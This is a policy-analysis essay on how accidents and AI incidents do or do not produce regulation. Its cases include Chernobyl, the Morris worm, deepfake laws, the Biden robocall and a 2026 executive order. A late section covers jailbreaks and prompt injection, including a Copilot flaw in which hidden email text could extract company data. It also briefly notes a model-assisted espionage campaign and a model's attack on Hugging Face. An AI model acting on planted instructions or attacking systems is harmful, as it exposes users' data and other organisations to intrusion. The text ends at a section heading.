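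Public investigation doesn't always prevent the next accident. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators quickly focused on an automatic system that had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American regulator told pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total to 346 deaths. Openness doesn't guarantee trust either, since the inquiries into Three Mile Island seem to have lowered local confidence in the NRC. Aviation's reputation probably depends as much on its falling death rate and on how many people fly without incident as on open investigation.

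### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It broke in by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords. A design mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use. The commonly cited figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the network, began as a rough guess.

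Programmers at several universities took the Morris worm apart and circulated fixes within days. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had paid for the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to take reports of attacks and coordinate the response. In 1990 a court convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, under a computer crime law that Congress had passed four years earlier.

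The worm is the closest of these cases to an AI security incident, because somebody released it deliberately and it exploited flaws that many systems shared. It produced hardly any lasting public fear, partly because few people outside universities and laboratories used the internet. It didn't make software safe either. One of the flaws it exploited was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into memory than it has set aside, and flaws of this kind remained common for decades. The response team made it easier to recover from attacks but didn't remove their causes.

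### What differed

| Case | Cause | Institution ready to act | Serious harm abroad | Fix available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Clear within months | Yes, a national regulator | No | Better training and control rooms | New rules and INPO, no treaty |
| Chernobyl | Clear, after Soviet secrecy | Yes, the IAEA | Yes | A duty to warn and help | Two conventions in five months |
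| Fukushima | Clear | Yes, the IAEA | Little | Better protection against floods and power cuts | A non-binding plan, national closures |
| Airliner crashes | Usually clear after investigation | Yes, permanent investigators | Often | Changes to aircraft, training and procedures | Steady technical reform |
| Morris worm | Clear within days | No | Little | Software patches | A new response team |

Every row has a clear cause and a usable fix, so both may be necessary for a quick and sensible response, but they can't explain why Chernobyl produced treaties and Fukushima didn't. Harm across borders is a more likely explanation, but it isn't enough alone. Covid-19 did enormous harm in every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and took more than three years to finish it, without the United States. The Option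 Space points out that nobody could settle where the virus came from, whereas Chernobyl's fallout could be traced directly to a Soviet reactor.

The worm is a counterexample to the idea that an institution must exist before an incident. The Pentagon could create one quickly because it already funded the network and did not need any other government to agree. The Option Space's argument about the IAEA holds up better for treaties, which do need other governments to agree.

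Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, and The Option Space describes its own list of conditions as a rough map rather than a predictive model. Deciding which cases belong in such a table is a bigger problem.

### Accidents that changed little

Writers choose famous accidents because of what followed them. Suppose 100 serious accidents happen, 45 of them get heavy news coverage, and new laws follow 5 of those 45. A historian who studies only those 5 will find heavy coverage every time and may conclude that coverage produces laws. But laws followed only about 11 percent of the heavily covered accidents.

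*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection by the research project AI Impacts, describes warning signs as events that activists use to put pressure on policymakers, and adds that the resulting policies matter for decades. A disaster that everybody ignored would be unlikely to qualify, so the collection favors cases that had an effect. Kuran and Sunstein also illustrate cascades with two cases in which the alarm succeeded, Love Canal and Alar.

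Several nuclear accidents are largely forgotten. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at Kyshtym, a Soviet military site, and contaminated the surrounding area. It is the only accident rated level 6 on the IAEA's scale, above Three Mile Island at level 5, but it received very little coverage in the Soviet Union or the West. A Swiss experimental reactor at Lucens had a level 5 accident in 1969, and Csereklyei found no effect on reactor construction worldwide. The IAEA adopted its scale in 1990, and its database includes only a few spectacular earlier accidents.

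An incident can lead to major change even when an earlier one of the same kind changed little. In 1964 the public learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings and more hospitals set up review committees, but the government's main medical research agency avoided responsibility. Congress did not pass a national law on research ethics until 1974, after reporters had exposed two more scandals. In one, researchers had deliberately infected children with hepatitis, and in the other, doctors had left black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. The Alabama study is therefore not evidence that a single exposure was enough to change the law.

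Events can also affect attitudes toward an unrelated technology. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep as warning signs for genetically modified food, but rates the relevance of both as low. Opposition to such food rose by more than ten points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The timing fits but doesn't prove that either event caused the rise.

The clearest case in the AI Impacts list of an incident that failed to change policy is the suspected escape of Covid-19 from a laboratory in Wuhan. In December 2023 the entry recorded "no significant policy changes". In May 2025 President Trump signed an order restricting federal funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous. A case that seems to have changed nothing after four years can look different after five, so the results of even a complete list would depend on when it was compiled.

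## How incidents reach policymakers

Many accidents get heavy news coverage but lead to no new law. One explanation is that officials act on a problem only when they have a solution they think will work and enough political support to adopt it.

### Streams and windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed this explanation in 1984. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon built on earlier research which suggested that problems, solutions and opportunities to decide often exist separately and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three "streams" of activity in government that run largely independently:

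- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as needing action. Statistics, feedback on existing programmes and dramatic events can all persuade them.
- In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions. Ideas tend to survive if they look technically feasible, affordable and compatible with officials' values.
- The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and which party holds power.

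A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who have been promoting a solution, then attach that solution to the problem officials are worried about. Love Canal fits this account because the EPA was already drafting a law on waste sites when the story broke.

The model helps explain why serious problems can go unaddressed for years. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that a problem doesn't get attention just because it is important, and that governments have understood tobacco in several ways over five decades, including as a source of jobs and tax revenue and as part of a public health epidemic. Like the social amplification framework, though, the model is better at describing the past than at forecasting, because a researcher who knows that a law passed can always conclude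 that a window was open.

### What makes an event "focusing"

Kingdon wrote that a disaster can "bowl over everything" that competes with it for officials' attention. But Kingdon also counted powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experiences as focusing events, and Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, had earlier compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some change what governments do. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland co-wrote, break Birkland's definition into four conditions:

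- The event is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals possible future harm.
- The harm falls mainly on one place or one community.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

The last condition probably matters because officials who learn of an event first can prepare an explanation or play down the danger before anyone asks about it. Birkland calls an event that meets all four conditions a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will get.

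DeLeo and colleagues found that Covid-19 met only part of the definition. The pandemic was rare and very harmful, but it wasn't sudden from an American point of view, it spread worldwide, and US health officials knew about it at least a week before the general public. It still dominated Congress, so an event that harms enough people evidently doesn't need to meet the other conditions. The researchers compared case counts for several new diseases with the number of entries about them in the record of congressional debates, across 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They report that an extra 1.7 million Covid cases was associated with almost 70 percent more entries. Their model expresses effects as logarithms, so the result actually implies that the entries roughly doubled.

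AI incidents fit the definition to different degrees. The table gives a judgement on five.

| Event | Sudden and rare | Harm | Concentrated | Public and officials learned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | Yes | One death | One city | Yes, or nearly |
| Arup theft, 2024 | Yes | HK$200 million lost | One company | Nearly, as police briefed the press within a week |
| AI-assisted espionage, 2025 | Rare, but not sudden | A few successful break-ins | About 30 targets worldwide | No, Anthropic published two months after noticing it |
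| Fable 5 bypass, 2026 | Yes | No known victims | No | No, officials acted on a private report |
| Cryptography weaknesses, 2026 | Yes | Possible future harm | No | No, the NSA issued its warning first |

The Fable 5 bypass fits Birkland's conditions poorly, yet it led to a government order. The conditions describe how an event can force officials to respond to public concern. They are much less informative about cases in which a company or an agency warns officials privately and those officials act before the public knows.

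### Attention without policy change

Even an event that meets every condition may produce only discussion. DeLeo and colleagues write that most disasters bring more negative coverage and more attention from policymakers, but many have no further effect. Their example is school shootings, which regularly reach the agenda but don't often change policy. On such divisive issues, advocates on each side flood the debate with their own account of the problem, partly to crowd out their opponents. By contrast, the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill helped to produce a law in 1990, after a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution.

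According to research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, one-off events tend not to open policy windows. Windows open more often after officials have repeatedly experienced a problem, including through neighbouring places. A new law doesn't prove that officials learned anything, because it may only give more money to existing programmes. Congress passed 11 laws in response to Covid between March and August 2020, but DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the immediate effects and did little to prevent another pandemic. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, also treats policymakers' learning as part of how attention leads to change.

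Members at the House hearing on AI-assisted espionage used the campaign to promote quite different remedies, as happened in the debates after school shootings. Advocates can use an opportunity for policy change more easily when they agree on a remedy.

### What 63 federal documents mention

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined how often such events appeared in early American AI policy. Schiff read 63 of the key AI strategy documents listed on the US government's website, dating from 2016 to 2020, and labelled each paragraph by subject. The documents totalled about 2,300 pages and were mainly executive-branch strategies, reports and requests for comment.

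Schiff sorted the events mentioned in these documents into two groups. "Traditional" events were technical advances, games, adoption by industry and government, military and international competition, and expert warnings. "Transformative" events were scandals, disasters and protests. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96 percent of the 274 mentions were traditional, which leaves about a dozen transformative mentions in 2,300 pages. Biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes were all in the news, but Schiff found very few of these incidents in the documents. The Tempe crash is the best match for Birkland's definition in the table above, so meeting that definition doesn't guarantee a place in national strategy.

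Schiff defined focusing events more loosely than Birkland did, so a stricter count would presumably have been even lower. But one person did all the labelling, and the categories make the study less informative about security than about ethics. A cyberattack by a foreign state could fall under military and international competition, and would then count as traditional. Officials were certainly thinking about security, since 54 of the documents discussed security or military problems. An official may also react to an incident without citing it in a strategy document, and Schiff didn't examine congressional hearings.

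Kingdon's policy stream offers one reason ethical concerns went no further. Schiff found that agencies were more ready to address problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, than inequality. A 2019 Commerce Department document reported wide agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical concerns, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done".

### Public discussion and Congress

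Officials might still respond to incidents indirectly, through what the public talks about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared three sets of weekly counts from 2017 to 2019:

- 4.9 million public posts on Twitter with the hashtag #AI
- 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress
- 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence

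Keyword searches identified which posts and articles discussed innovation, ethics or international competition. A model then estimated how much more Congress posted in weeks when the public or the newspaper was one standard deviation more active than usual.

| Subject | Increase in Congress's posts when the public posted more | Increase when the New York Times published more |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 13.1% |
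| Innovation | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 13.1% (could be chance) | 13.6% (could be chance) |
| International competition | 3.7% (could be chance) | 3.7% (could be chance) |

The 22.4 percent increase amounts to about 1.5 extra posts a week from all of Congress. When Congress was unusually active, the public posted only 2.4 percent more. A second model, which looked at effects over the following weeks, also suggested that the public influenced Congress and not the reverse. Schiff concluded that Congress followed the public in its attention to AI in general, but not in its attention to AI ethics.

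The finding about ethics is weaker than it sounds. The estimate of 13.1 percent equals the newspaper's effect on attention to AI in general, which Schiff counted as real. With only 413 congressional posts about ethics in three years, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, people using the hashtag probably didn't drive the growth in Congress's attention to ethics. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half of them, while its share of public posts rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent.

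The study also doesn't show what part incidents played, because the models didn't account for them. If a self-driving car kills somebody, members of the public and members of Congress may both post about it that week without either group responding to the other. People who add #AI to their posts are a poor sample of the public, since many of them probably work in technology.

Both studies end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Schiff warns against assuming that the patterns continued. The finding that officials rarely mention scandals is probably the most out of date, at least for security. Since then, a Federal Reserve governor has cited Arup in a speech, and two House subcommittees have held a hearing that discussed the espionage campaign at length. Finding out how typical these examples are would require repeating the count on newer documents. The preference for problems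 with feasible solutions seems more likely to have lasted, because it depends more on how agencies work than on how well known AI is.

### What officials say they believe

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release.

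| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise is far too large to be sampling error. Yet the officials' views on specific effects, such as surveillance or job losses, barely changed. They may have become readier to regulate because AI was suddenly prominent rather than because they had learned of a particular danger. But each official answered only some of the questions about effects, while everyone answered the one about regulation, so the survey was better at detecting a change in views on regulation. On a broader question, the share who expected AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, although that question was also part of an experiment within the survey.

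Hatz and colleagues connect the change to ChatGPT and don't attribute it to any incident. They questioned different people each year, so they can't say which officials changed their minds or why.

In late 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). Of those offices, 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 73 percent called its social and ethical risks a major concern. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because only about 2 percent replied and legislators already interested in AI were probably more likely to do so.

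In both surveys, officials from the two parties differed more on what to do about AI than on how much it worried them. Among state legislators, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered the social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67 percent of Democrats favoured formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Concern could still differ by party over specific uses, such as policing, where about half of Democrats thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

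Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators whom they considered most important to listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and members of the public somewhat higher. Democrats gave more weight to academics and international bodies. These answers are self-reported, and legislators have reason to overstate how much they listen to voters.

Neither survey included a question about a particular incident, so the results don't show how much incidents influence officials compared with party or constituents. Most likely, an incident or the public's reaction to it can influence when officials discuss AI, while party has more influence on which remedy they support.

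### Five routes to an official

Officials may first learn of an incident from the press. Congress also influences press coverage. Schiff found that the New York Times published 8.5 percent more articles on AI in weeks when Congress was unusually active.

Police and intelligence agencies can brief officials in more detail, and sometimes sooner, but their information is only as good as their records. Hong Kong's police, for instance, keep no count of blackmail cases that involve AI.

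Companies often know the most about an attack on their own systems and have the most to gain or lose from how officials understand it. Amazon's chief executive helped alert the White House to the Fable 5 bypass, and Barr's speech included a statistic from Signicat, the identity-check company.

Legislators can question such accounts in public at a hearing, where an old incident may also come up if a bill makes it relevant. In 2019 an Idaho committee considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial, and some members doubted that the bill was needed. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union then described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Jacobson and colleagues write that the example interested legislators who had opposed regulation.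 Like the participants in the experiments on algorithmic transference, these legislators were generalising from one system's failure to a different system. The Medicaid case provided little evidence about whether the court software was accurate, but it was fair evidence that the state could get into trouble by relying on calculations that outsiders couldn't check.

Other factors besides the testimony helped the bill pass. The committee passed it only narrowly. Both chambers backed it unanimously after the sponsor dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias but kept the requirement to make its workings public. The bail insurance industry, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft the bill.

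Victims can tell policymakers about an incident themselves, as Lois Gibbs did about Love Canal. AI security incidents may produce fewer such witnesses because the victims are often companies that would rather not be named. Arup stayed anonymous for months, and police never named the trading company in the similar theft that May. Anthropic described the targets of the espionage campaign to Congress only in general terms. As a result, legislators can easily hear more from AI companies than from the people AI has harmed.

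### Specialists and the public

Specialists can recognise a danger before an incident makes it widely known. In 2006 Birkland contrasted a flu pandemic, which experts can anticipate as cases accumulate, with an earthquake. Prompt injection is more like the pandemic, because engineers can see the weakness before any attack happens. People who rely on the news have much less reason to worry about it.

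Whether officials hear from specialists depends partly on where they work. Schiff found references to experts in 57 of the 63 federal documents, and to public opinion in only 13. Local officials seem to have less help, since just over half told Hatz and colleagues they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. State legislators of both parties, on average, ranked academics second among seven sources of advice on AI's ethical and social effects.

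Specialists can also put an alarming figure in perspective. After the legislator quoted a tenfold increase in deepfakes, the Hong Kong police gave a count of three cases. But specialists can be wrong too, as at Three Mile Island, where nobody knew at first that the core had melted.

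## Which AI incidents led to new rules

If officials had already drafted a remedy when an incident happened, the incident probably affected only the remedy's timing or how many people backed it. In some of the cases below, little followed. Nothing had gone wrong in two of the cases, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Event | Harm | Remedy already drafted | Organised opposition | Outcome | Time taken |
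|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 (EU) | None | Yes, an AI law proposed in 2021 | France, Germany, Italy and some companies | Binding duties for general-purpose models | 12 months to agreement |
| ChatGPT's release (Britain) | None | No | Little, as nothing was binding | A summit and a testing institute, no law | 11 months |
| Fake nude images of schoolgirls, October 2023 | Sexual humiliation of children | Partly, in a bill from May 2023 | Digital rights groups | The Take It Down Act | 19 months |
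| Fake Biden robocall, January 2024 | Thousands of homes told not to vote | Yes, in a regulator's inquiry | None | A ruling on AI voices | 18 days |
| AI-assisted espionage, disclosed November 2025 | A few successful break-ins | Several, which legislators disagreed about | Defenders of open models | A House hearing | One month |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | Partly, in voluntary testing agreements | David Sacks and technology executives | An order on voluntary early access | About two months |
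| Fable 5 bypass, June 2026 | None known | No, but export powers existed | No time for any | A binding order, lifted after 18 days | 3 days from the model's release |
| OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | A break-in at another company | Partly, in a bill from June | Unclear | Bills, none passed by September | |

Agencies that already had the legal power to act without a vote in Congress got results fastest. The amount of harm an incident caused had little to do with how quickly results came.

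### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of homes received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use them therefore need the consent of the people they call.

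Most of the work behind the ruling was done before the calls, although it looks like a fast response to them. The FCC pointed out in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that it had already taken this view in an inquiry the previous November. On January 16, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general wrote to the FCC that existing law probably covered simulated voices (JD Supra, 2024). No commenter opposed the conclusion. The ruling cites the New Hampshire calls only in a footnote, next to a story about scammers who imitate relatives in distress, but Commissioner Geoffrey Starks gave the calls as the leading example in a separate statement.

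The FCC would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without the robocalls, probably within months, but the calls may explain why it took less than three weeks.

The ruling was also narrower than the FCC's headline, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". A law firm's alert, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), explained that such calls remain legal but face the same restrictions as other recorded or artificial voices. Someone faking the president's voice is unlikely to seek the consent those restrictions require, so the main practical gain was that state attorneys general could sue.

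The FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine against Steve Kramer, the political consultant who organised the calls, for disguising the number they came from, which was illegal whether or not he used an AI voice. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a New Hampshire jury then acquitted him of 22 criminal charges. Kramer said he had meant the calls as a warning about AI. If so, he staged the incident to bring about new rules, but as a defendant he had good reason to say that.

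Two other remedies were already under consideration when the calls went out, and neither was adopted. Senators from both parties had introduced a bill in 2023 to ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, but it did not pass before that Congress ended. The Federal Election Commission had been considering its own rule. It decided against one in September 2024, saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used. Both proposals faced objections about free speech, and the election commission's also faced objections about its legal authority, whereas the FCC only had to interpret a word in a law it already enforced.

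### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an AI tool to make fake nude images of her and several of her friends and sent the images around their school. Girls at a New Jersey high school had a similar experience that month. Berry's family went to their senator, Ted Cruz, who introduced the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

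Cruz introduced his bill after the incident, but the idea was older. Representative Joseph Morelle had introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes in May 2023, and nearly every state already punished people for sharing real intimate images. Congress would probably have passed some federal law eventually, since other cases kept occurring. But Berry's case seems to have influenced what the law contained. Her images stayed on Snapchat for months, until Cruz's office contacted the company, and the 48-hour rule addresses that problem.

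The far more famous case of Taylor Swift had less effect on the law. Fake sexual images of her spread to millions of people in January 2024, and within days senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act to let victims sue. The Senate passed it that July, but it died in the House. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive, who told a conference in Dublin in 2026 that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". Another speaker, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University, said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children", which may be part of the reason the schoolgirl's case succeeded and Swift's did not.

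Digital rights groups opposed the Take It Down Act, arguing that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the removal deadline and that people could abuse the process. Several large platforms supported the bill, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The objections may have been sound, but few legislators wanted to vote against a bill to protect children from sexual abuse.

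Sharing a sexual deepfake became a specific offence in England and Wales on January 31, 2024, less than a week after the Swift images spread, but the images did not prompt the law. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had recommended the change in 2022, and Parliament had passed it in October 2023.

A later British case is better evidence that an incident can affect the rules. In June 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create such images, even without sharing them, but the government didn't bring the offence into force immediately. Around the new year, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and did so on a huge scale. The government brought the offence into force within weeks. The outcry probably ended the delay, but Parliament had already passed the law.

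In March 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive requiring every member state to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. The EU adopted it in May 2024 and gave governments until June 2027 to comply. The proposal predates ChatGPT, the Swift images and the school cases, so none of them could have prompted it.

### ChatGPT, a shock without an accident

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within months, people who had paid little attention to AI were using it and governments began to revise their plans, although the release itself had harmed nobody.

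Drafts of the EU's AI Act show what changed after ChatGPT's release. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with most duties attached to particular uses, such as hiring or policing. Member states agreed on their version on December 6, 2022, too soon after the release for ChatGPT to have influenced it much. That version covered general-purpose AI but left the details to a later decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the models behind chatbots. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. The final deal that December required documentation from developers of all general-purpose models, and safety testing for the most powerful ones.

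Without ChatGPT, the EU would still have adopted an AI Act with much the same rules for high-risk uses, but its rules for general-purpose models would probably have been less extensive and come later.

In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some customers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority then ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the service was unavailable there for about four weeks. Like the FCC, the authority used an existing law.

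Britain changed direction more sharply, but with less legal effect. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) argues that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's release alone did not cause the shift. In March 2023, four months after the release, the government still proposed to leave AI to existing regulators without a new law. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development appeared the same month, and in May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. Britain hosted it that November and set up an institute to test models.

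Britain might well have held some kind of AI summit anyway, because Sunak wanted the country to lead in the technology, but a focus on catastrophic risks seems less likely. The government didn't pass an AI law that year, so Britain is an example of a large shock that produced a new institution without binding rules.

### From Mythos Preview to the order of June 2

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it restricted access to selected organisations. Although nobody had attacked anything with the model, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines.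 *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces President Trump's June executive order to Mythos.

The order took shape as follows:

- **Early 2026.** The Commerce Department announced agreements with leading AI companies to test their models before release.
- **May.** Officials drafted an order inviting developers to give the government up to 90 days' early access. Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the president asked for mandatory testing instead.
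- **May 21.** The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington.
- **June 2.** Trump signed an order with up to 30 days' early access.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, telephoned the president on the morning of May 21. Sacks reportedly passed on the worry that a voluntary system could turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the AI executive order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, pointed out that much of the president's movement favours regulating AI, so the opposition that mattered was small and well connected.

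The shorter access period was the only substantive difference between the two versions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The leaked draft already had the clause on licensing AI models, so the clause was not a new concession to critics. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the new version forbids agencies to license models, but the clause is weaker than a ban. It provides only that "this section" of the order does not authorise licensing, so an agency with powers from another law could still block a model.

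Ten days later one did. The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Rival readings of the order

Commentators disagreed about whether the order was trivial or the start of government control over AI releases.

CSIS thought it changed very little because participation was voluntary and most major developers had already agreed to similar tests. Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly criticized the postponed draft as about as mild as a federal response could be. They thought a voluntary scheme should be the minimum, but the administration was treating it as the most it would accept.

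Others saw a real change in attitude. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) called it a small but meaningful shift and gave two causes, Mythos and the approaching midterm elections. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) went much further. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* focused on the order's test for deciding which models are powerful enough to be covered. A future government that wanted mandatory review would need such a test.

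A third group concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared it for wide release on July 8. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called this a licensing system whose requirements nobody, including the administration, knew. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agreed. The first think tank leans right and the second is progressive, so their agreement carries more weight than either opinion alone.

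*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so developers have to approach the government to find out. Officials also help choose which "trusted partners" get early access, which makes cooperation commercially valuable. Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to refuse after what happened to Anthropic.

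Part of the disagreement is about timing. Writers who saw little or modest change were mostly judging the order's text in the days around its release, while the licensing argument relies on what the government did afterwards. That later evidence is strong, but it is evidence about the administration more than about the order. The Commerce Department used older export powers to stop Fable 5, and could have done so even if Trump had never signed the order. OpenAI had most reason to fear another such directive.

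The cut from 90 to 30 days makes almost no difference if developers can ignore the scheme. If they can't, it spares them up to two months of delay per model, in an industry that had recently released six models within three months.

The White House has not released the details that would help settle the question. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on August 3 that the scheme's rules were complete, but did not describe them. The rules were still secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces aren't independent judgements.

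Without Mythos, the administration probably would not have issued an order on AI security that spring, since it had spent more than a year removing AI rules. But OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, so Washington would likely have had the same worry within months. The order was mild more because of its opponents than because of the event. The announcement of a dangerous ability brought AI to the president's attention, and one phone call was then enough to delay the order.

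### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The Fable 5 directive is the clearest case of a binding government order that followed a particular jailbreak. It left some lasting arrangements behind. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale has four parts:

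- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with other tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first part of the scale, because weaker models could do the same things. The company clearly benefits from a scale that gives that result. But the government had no published standard when it acted. Anthropic also warned that no company could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

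Other official documents address this type of attack without relying on a single event. The American standards agency NIST published guidance on generative AI in July 2024 that cites researchers' demonstrations of prompt injection. Britain's voluntary code of practice on AI security, from January 2025, gives prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own security rules. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist inputs designed to make them fail, a requirement the Commission proposed in 2021. Specialists identified the weakness and addressed it in guidance and law before the public had heard of it.

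Even so, no single prompt injection has had the influence on legislators that the robocall or Berry's case had. Several explanations are plausible.

Legislatures are probably less likely to act when an incident has no visible victim. Berry could appear before senators, whereas a company whose assistant leaked a few files would prefer to keep the leak private. But some rules are made without a victim. The Fable 5 bypass had none, and the Commerce Department still acted within days.

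The robocall and the prompt injection incidents both had technical causes, but the FCC had a remedy ready for the robocall. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully prevented, and a legislature can't sensibly order companies to install a fix that doesn't exist. It could restrict what an assistant may do after reading outside text, but companies would probably fight such a rule because it would interfere with how they design their products.

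Quick repairs also take away the urgency to make new rules. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let hidden text in an email extract a company's data. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and politicians had little left to demand. The Fable 5 controls likewise ended once Anthropic had trained a new filter. In both cases the company fixed one route of attack, but the general weakness remained.

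A fourth explanation is that existing law already makes breaking into a computer a crime, whether or not the intruder uses AI. The June 2 order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for this under existing laws. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) lists those laws. Legislators may therefore feel little need for a new offence, though punishing attackers does not make the assistants safer.

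Of these four factors, the lack of a remedy probably explains the most. It also fits the sexual deepfake cases, where legislators could make the obvious demand that platforms take the images down.

### The Hugging Face attack and the midterms

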